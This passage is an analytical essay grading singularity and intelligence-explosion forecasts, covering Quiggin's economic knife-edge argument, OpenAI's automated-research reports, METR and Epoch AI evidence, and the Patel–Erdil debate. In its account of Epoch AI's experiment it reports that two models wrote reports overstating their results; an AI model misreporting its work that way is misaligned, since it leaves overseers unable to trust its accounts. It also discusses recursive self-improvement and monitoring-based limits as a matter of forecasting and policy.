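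In 2016 Kurzweil still thought his 2029 date could be met, while the median AI researcher didn't expect machines to do every task until 2061. Under Platt's law, which says that AI forecasts always put the date about 30 years away, he should have moved his to about 2046. He has kept it instead, so his expected wait has fallen from 24 years in 2005 to three in 2026. Because the date is fixed, the forecast can be proved wrong, though that doesn't make it right.

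### Cheaper computing and economic growth

Quiggin doubted that faster chips would transform the rest of the economy. He had waited six weeks for Kurzweil's book to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a book to come by steamship. A reader replied that publishing contracts, not technology, had caused the delay. But this supports Quiggin's doubt, because faster chips do not remove contractual delays either.

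If computing power doubles every two years, it increases about a thousandfold in twenty. In his review, Quiggin describes two possible outcomes. People might use computers for mostly the same things as before, only faster and almost for free, and computing would eventually stop adding to growth. Or computers might take over more and more of what people do, as they had with photography and music, and those activities would then improve as fast as chips. He thought the rate of technical progress in communications had jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990. A few years of growth like that across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts irrelevant.

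Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. With a constant elasticity e, the amount people buy is proportional to (price)⁻ᵉ, so their total spending is proportional to (price)¹⁻ᵉ. The table shows what happens if the price falls to a thousandth of its old level.

| Elasticity | Computing bought | Total spending on computing |
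|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 times as much | Half as much |
| 1.0 | 1,000 times as much | The same |
| 1.1 | 2,000 times as much | Twice as much |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | 32 times as much |

Computing shrinks as a share of the economy if the elasticity is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Quiggin called this a "knife-edge", because growth continues at around 3% a year only if the elasticity stays very close to 1. He thought it was slightly above 1 in 2005. He was unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out very fast growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

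So far, economic growth has stayed roughly steady. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that between 2002 and 2024, US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book. The economist Charles Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but to add only modestly to growth for a while, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

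Quiggin republished his review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The subtitle is a joke about forecasts that never get closer, so it is too vague to grade. In November he republished the review with a new introduction under its old title, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He wrote that AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged. In that case, he wrote, companies would lose most of the money they had invested in data centres. He called this "a bit more plausible" than AI taking over the economy, but added that nobody could tell for sure.

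Quiggin's argument is stronger against forecasts of explosive growth than against Vinge's forecast. A superhuman machine could exist for years before it measurably raised growth, especially if people used it mainly for mathematics. Quiggin also accepts that AI would take over the economy if superintelligent agents were developed, and the elasticity of demand for today's computing is weak evidence of whether they will be.

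### How much AI research can AI do?

AI has to become good at AI research before Good's feedback loop can start. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

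A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. For the heaviest users, the figure reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

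The success rate doubled in seven months. If the odds of success kept rising as fast as they did in that period, agents would complete about 90% of such tasks by March 2028. But a research project consists of many tasks, and an agent that completed each one 90% of the time would complete 20 in a row only about one time in eight. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, so the 46% does not measure the share of all research that agents could do.

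The slowest steps limit how much faster research can go. Under one of Quiggin's posts, a reader cited Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. If agents did half of all research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research overall would go only twice as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress slower than one might infer from its figures for code and experiments. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

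Another sign of rapid progress is the faster fall in pretraining loss, the average penalty for a model's predictions of the next word in text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own program code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely next words the model was in effect choosing between fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

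Delayed human research, rather than AI agents, could explain part of the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to train larger models for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary human research at once. If the faster rate lasted nine months, the loss fell by about 0.117 in that time. The average fall over those nine months and the two years before them was about 0.06 a year, still nearly three times the old rate.

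It is also unclear how much a lower loss matters. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. General measures of ability do not show a similar break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers.

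Those general measures did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason step by step. The blogger nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first speed-up, so nostalgebraist suspects that the second was also due to reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted on a large scale later. This is a good objection to treating the 2025 speed-up as the start of an intelligence explosion, because a real feedback loop should make the same company speed up repeatedly.

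An experiment by Epoch AI, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), provides the clearest evidence against an early explosion. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method. Agents can apparently do much of the routine work long before they can come up with the main idea.

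Outsiders cannot easily check how fast the companies are progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to read it.

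The companies might also slow down on purpose. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said he hopes they will. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Vinge thought such restraint could not last, because the advantages of automation are so large that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. If Pachocki succeeds, Vinge's date could be missed even if the technology is ready.

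### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how quickly it advanced in mathematics.

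The computer scientist Scott Aaronson went further. He had earlier criticised Kurzweil, in an essay called *The Singularity Is Far*, for seeing exponential curves everywhere. But in a September 2026 post quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he wrote that the singularity "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed". He still unloads his own dishwasher, but he does not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. His test is whether he would have recognised the recent news as the beginning of a singularity if he had seen it twenty years earlier. This test does not show how long the rest of the singularity would take.

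Mathematics may also be a poor guide to AI research, because a computer can check a proof faster than it can test an idea about AI. Testing an idea can mean training a model, which takes time and money, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. In Epoch AI's experiment, the models fell far short even though the goal was measurable. Patel could reply that AI was also poor at research mathematics not long before it became very good at it.

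The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), which Patel published, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Even a 20% chance of this within about two years is concerning. Erdil and Patel also disagree less than their dates suggest, because Patel's date is for AI that matches experts, while Erdil's 2040 is for fully automating work, which could take years longer even if AI surpassed experts much sooner.

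The experiments so far fit Erdil's numbers somewhat better than Patel's, because agents are weakest at finding new ideas, which an intelligence explosion needs most. But the success rate at OpenAI doubled within a year, so that could change well before the end of 2030.

### Was it only a small leap?

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use language fluently, and Vinge thought that machines smarter than people would soon follow machines as smart as people. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, preserved in Elon University's database of predictions, he called the step from one to the other "only a small leap". In his paper he imagined the "Post-Human era" beginning within a month or two of the breakthrough, or even within a day or two.

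If machines came to understand text between 2020 and 2025, judged by what they can do, then between one and six years have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. That is much longer than the month or two Vinge expected, but he was counting from machines that match people at everything, not only at reading. Good and Vinge expected one general intelligence to pass the human level in all subjects at about the same time. Language models have instead passed it in different years for different subjects, and in some subjects they have not passed it yet.

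Within a single subject, AI has sometimes gone from failing to beating the best humans in a short time. ChatGPT failed the University of Tokyo's entrance exams in 2024 and beat the best human applicants in 2026. If AI research goes the same way, AI may match the best researchers only briefly before surpassing them. However, an exam has a top mark, while nobody knows how much harder each further improvement in AI will be to find.

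Thorstad's main objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024) is that the hypothesis relies on growth assumptions for which its defenders have given too little evidence. Good ideas tend to become harder to find, so a machine that becomes twice as good at research may need all of that added ability just to keep improving at the same rate. If so, Yudkowsky's chain reaction might fade out.

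The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030. She argues that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build something smarter than people, since anyone who could would have built it already. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), Olle Häggström replies that the same reasoning would also lead to false conclusions. Language models are a good counterexample, because training finds operations that their developers could not have listed. Hattiangadi is right that the date is speculative, but developers could still find a method by 2030 that nobody knows today.

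### What would settle the open forecasts

Sam Altman announced on a podcast in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. Experts quoted in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter. Gary Marcus complains in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that nobody knows what the word means. The open forecasts can be graded more strictly if each is judged by the event its author described.

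| Forecast | Comes true if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by March 2028 | An AI system conducts AI research under human supervision, including choosing which ideas to test | People still have to supply the main ideas in April 2028 |
| Kurzweil, by 2029 | One AI can do everything that any person can | Anyone can name an ordinary human task it cannot do at the end of 2029 |
| Vinge, 2005–2030 | Something clearly more intelligent than people exists and drives research | 2031 begins without it |
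| Patel, by 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field | Experts in some field are still clearly better when 2031 begins |
| Kurzweil, 2045 | People who have merged with AI are a million or a billion times more intelligent | No such merger has happened by the end of 2045 |

OpenAI did not define its researcher this precisely, so the first row might be stricter than the company would accept. The table omits Erdil's 20% forecast because a single outcome cannot refute it. The forecast would receive a Brier score of 0.04 if no such explosion happens before 2029 and 0.64 if one does.

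Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is the hardest of the near ones to meet, because "everything" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. A machine could win his bet with Mitch Kapor without being able to do either. Vinge's forecast requires no robots and allows an extra year. A machine that was far better than people at research but could not do physical work would probably meet Vinge's forecast but not Kurzweil's.
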